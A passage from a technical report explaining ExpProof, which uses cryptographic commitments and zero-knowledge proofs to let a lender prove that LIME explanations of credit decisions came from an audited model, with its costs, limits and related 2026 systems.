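One tool is a commitment, a short string that the lender computes from the model's weights and publishes. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender cannot later produce different weights that match it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a commitment can tie an audit to later decisions. The auditor approves a committed model, and the lender then proves to each customer that the decision came from that model. Everyone must see the same commitment, or the lender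 could show one string to the auditor and another to its customers. If the lender updates the model, it has to publish a new string, so the auditor can see that the old results may no longer apply.

The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof. It lets someone who holds a secret convince another person that a statement about the secret is true, without revealing anything more. In ExpProof, the secret is the model's weights. The statement is that these weights match the commitment, and that running LIME with them on this application produces this explanation.

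1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes commitments to its weights and to a secret random number $r_p$. The structure of the model and the LIME settings are public.
2. The applicant sends an application and a random number of their own, $r_v$.
3. The lender adds the two numbers and puts the total into a public hash function, which scrambles it into the random values that LIME needs to invent neighbouring applications.
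4. The lender runs the model on the application and on 300 neighbours, fits LIME, and returns the decision, the five largest coefficients and a proof.
5. The applicant's computer checks the proof against the published commitments.

The shared random number stops the lender from rerunning LIME until it gets a convenient explanation. For example, suppose the numbers run from 0 to 9 and wrap round. The lender has committed to 7 and the applicant sends 5, so the total is 2. The lender chose 7 before it saw the 5, and the applicant chose 5 without knowing the 7, so neither could control the result.

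Proving every step of LIME's calculation would be slow, so ExpProof checks the answer instead of repeating the work. LIME's coefficients $w$ should minimise

$$P(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1,$$

where $X$ holds the $n$ neighbours, $y$ holds the model's outputs on them, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty on large coefficients. A second function, $D(v)=-\frac n2\lVert v\rVert^2-v^\top y$, is never greater than the lowest possible value of $P$, provided that no entry of $X^\top v$ is larger than $\alpha$ in size. If $w^*$ is the best possible answer and $\hat w$ is the lender's, then

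$$P(\hat w)-P(w^*)\ \le\ P(\hat w)-D(v).$$

The lender supplies a suitable $v$ and proves that the right-hand side is at most 0.001. For example, if $P(\hat w)$ were 0.1204 and $D(v)$ were 0.1198, no other coefficients could lower $P$ by more than 0.0006.

### What the proof costs

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three data sets with 14 to 23 features. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units, with fewer than a thousand parameters in total, and their random forests had five or six trees. For the networks, a standard LIME explanation took at most 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to verify, with a proof of at most 13 KB. The lender's side ran on a server with 64 processors, which at 1.5 minutes per proof could prove the explanations for 960 refusals a day.

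Proofs take longer for larger models. Proving the network's outputs on the application and its neighbours took 42 seconds with two layers and 319 seconds with 40, while the time for the other steps hardly changed. More neighbours would also add time. If the time grows in proportion to their number, proving the smallest network's outputs for the 5,000 neighbours that Ribeiro and colleagues used would take nearly 12 minutes, not counting the other steps.

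Yadav and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 15 minutes to prove one output of a language model with 13 billion parameters. Proving 301 outputs at that speed would take more than three days. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), such proofs still require far too much computation for the largest models, and none of the four vendors it examined offers them. A lender's model would be much smaller, but a forest of several hundred trees is far larger than one of five or six.

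The cryptography also requires whole numbers, so the team rounded the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent. An auditor should test the rounded model, since the lender has committed to that one.

A variant called BorderLIME handles applicants so far from the boundary that all their neighbours get the same decision. It moves outwards from the applicant in several directions until the decision changes, then explains the closest point where it changed. For networks, its explanations were at least as faithful as standard LIME's, but a proof took almost five minutes. The letter would also describe the model's behaviour around the point BorderLIME found, which may be some distance from the applicant.

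### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the decision and the explanation both came from the committed model, and that the lender ran the agreed procedure on it. Such a proof would expose substituted answers, which auditors who had only labels could not detect in the experiments on small classifiers. It would not show that the application contained the right data, or that the lender acted on the model's decision.

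A valid proof also does not show that LIME describes the model well. The first section's lender, which requires both a job and an account, could attach a valid proof to a linear surrogate that misses every score by 0.1. The lender could easily report this kind of error, because the squared error on the neighbours is already part of $P(\hat w)$. Publishing that figure with each proof would help the applicant judge how far to trust the explanation, but it would also reveal slightly more about the model.

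A model that discriminates by postcode would also produce valid proofs. Its explanations might not mention postcode, because ExpProof's letters list only five features and a model may have more than 20.

ExpProof removes one of the four choices that Bordt and colleagues identified, the reference data, because its version of LIME uses none. It limits two others, the method and its settings, by fixing them in advance for all applicants. The lender can no longer tailor them to each letter, but if the lender chooses them, it can still choose ones that suit it overall. Yadav and colleagues assume that the settings are chosen honestly, and that assumption would be safer if a regulator chose them.

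The lender is still free to choose its model. Yadav and colleagues assume honest training, but acknowledge that someone could train a model to make biased decisions with innocent-looking explanations. Preventing that would require a proof of training. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a widely used method for building boosted trees. It proves that a model resulted from running XGBoost on a particular data set, but not that the data were suitable. Testing the finished model helps, but Luck and colleagues warn that a certificate based on test data the provider already knew may not hold for new cases. The auditor should therefore collect fresh cases and withhold them until the lender has committed to its model.

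ExpProof does not prevent copying either. It guarantees that the proof reveals nothing beyond the decision and the explanation, but a competitor can still learn from those.

### Related systems from 2026

*Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) applies the same idea to images. Its system uses a small neural network to check satellite photographs of land whose owners claim carbon credits for planting trees. The operator proves that it ran the network correctly. If an owner disputes the result, a human jury also sees a map of the areas that influenced it, with a proof that the operator computed the map correctly. The maps use activity inside the network, so they are not model-agnostic. The proofs add enough cost that the system is economical only if disputes are rare.

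*ZK-Value* (2026) proves Shapley values in zero knowledge, but these values divide credit among training examples instead of input features. They could help decide how much to pay a data supplier, but not explain why a lender refused an applicant.

Another approach is to prove only the model's answers and let the auditor work out the explanations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims to reduce the computation this takes by letting the person checking an answer look up selected parts of the committed model and of the calculation. This is meant to catch a provider that used a different model, though it presumably reveals some of the weights.

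For an auditor with query access, proofs of the model's individual outputs may be more useful than a proof of an explanation. The auditor, rather than the lender, could then make three of the four choices: the method, the settings and the reference data. For the smallest network in ExpProof, proving each output took about 0.14 seconds. At that rate, the lender could prove 10,000 outputs in about 23 minutes, enough for two LIME explanations with 5,000 neighbours each or for several thousand direct tests of whether postcode changes a decision.
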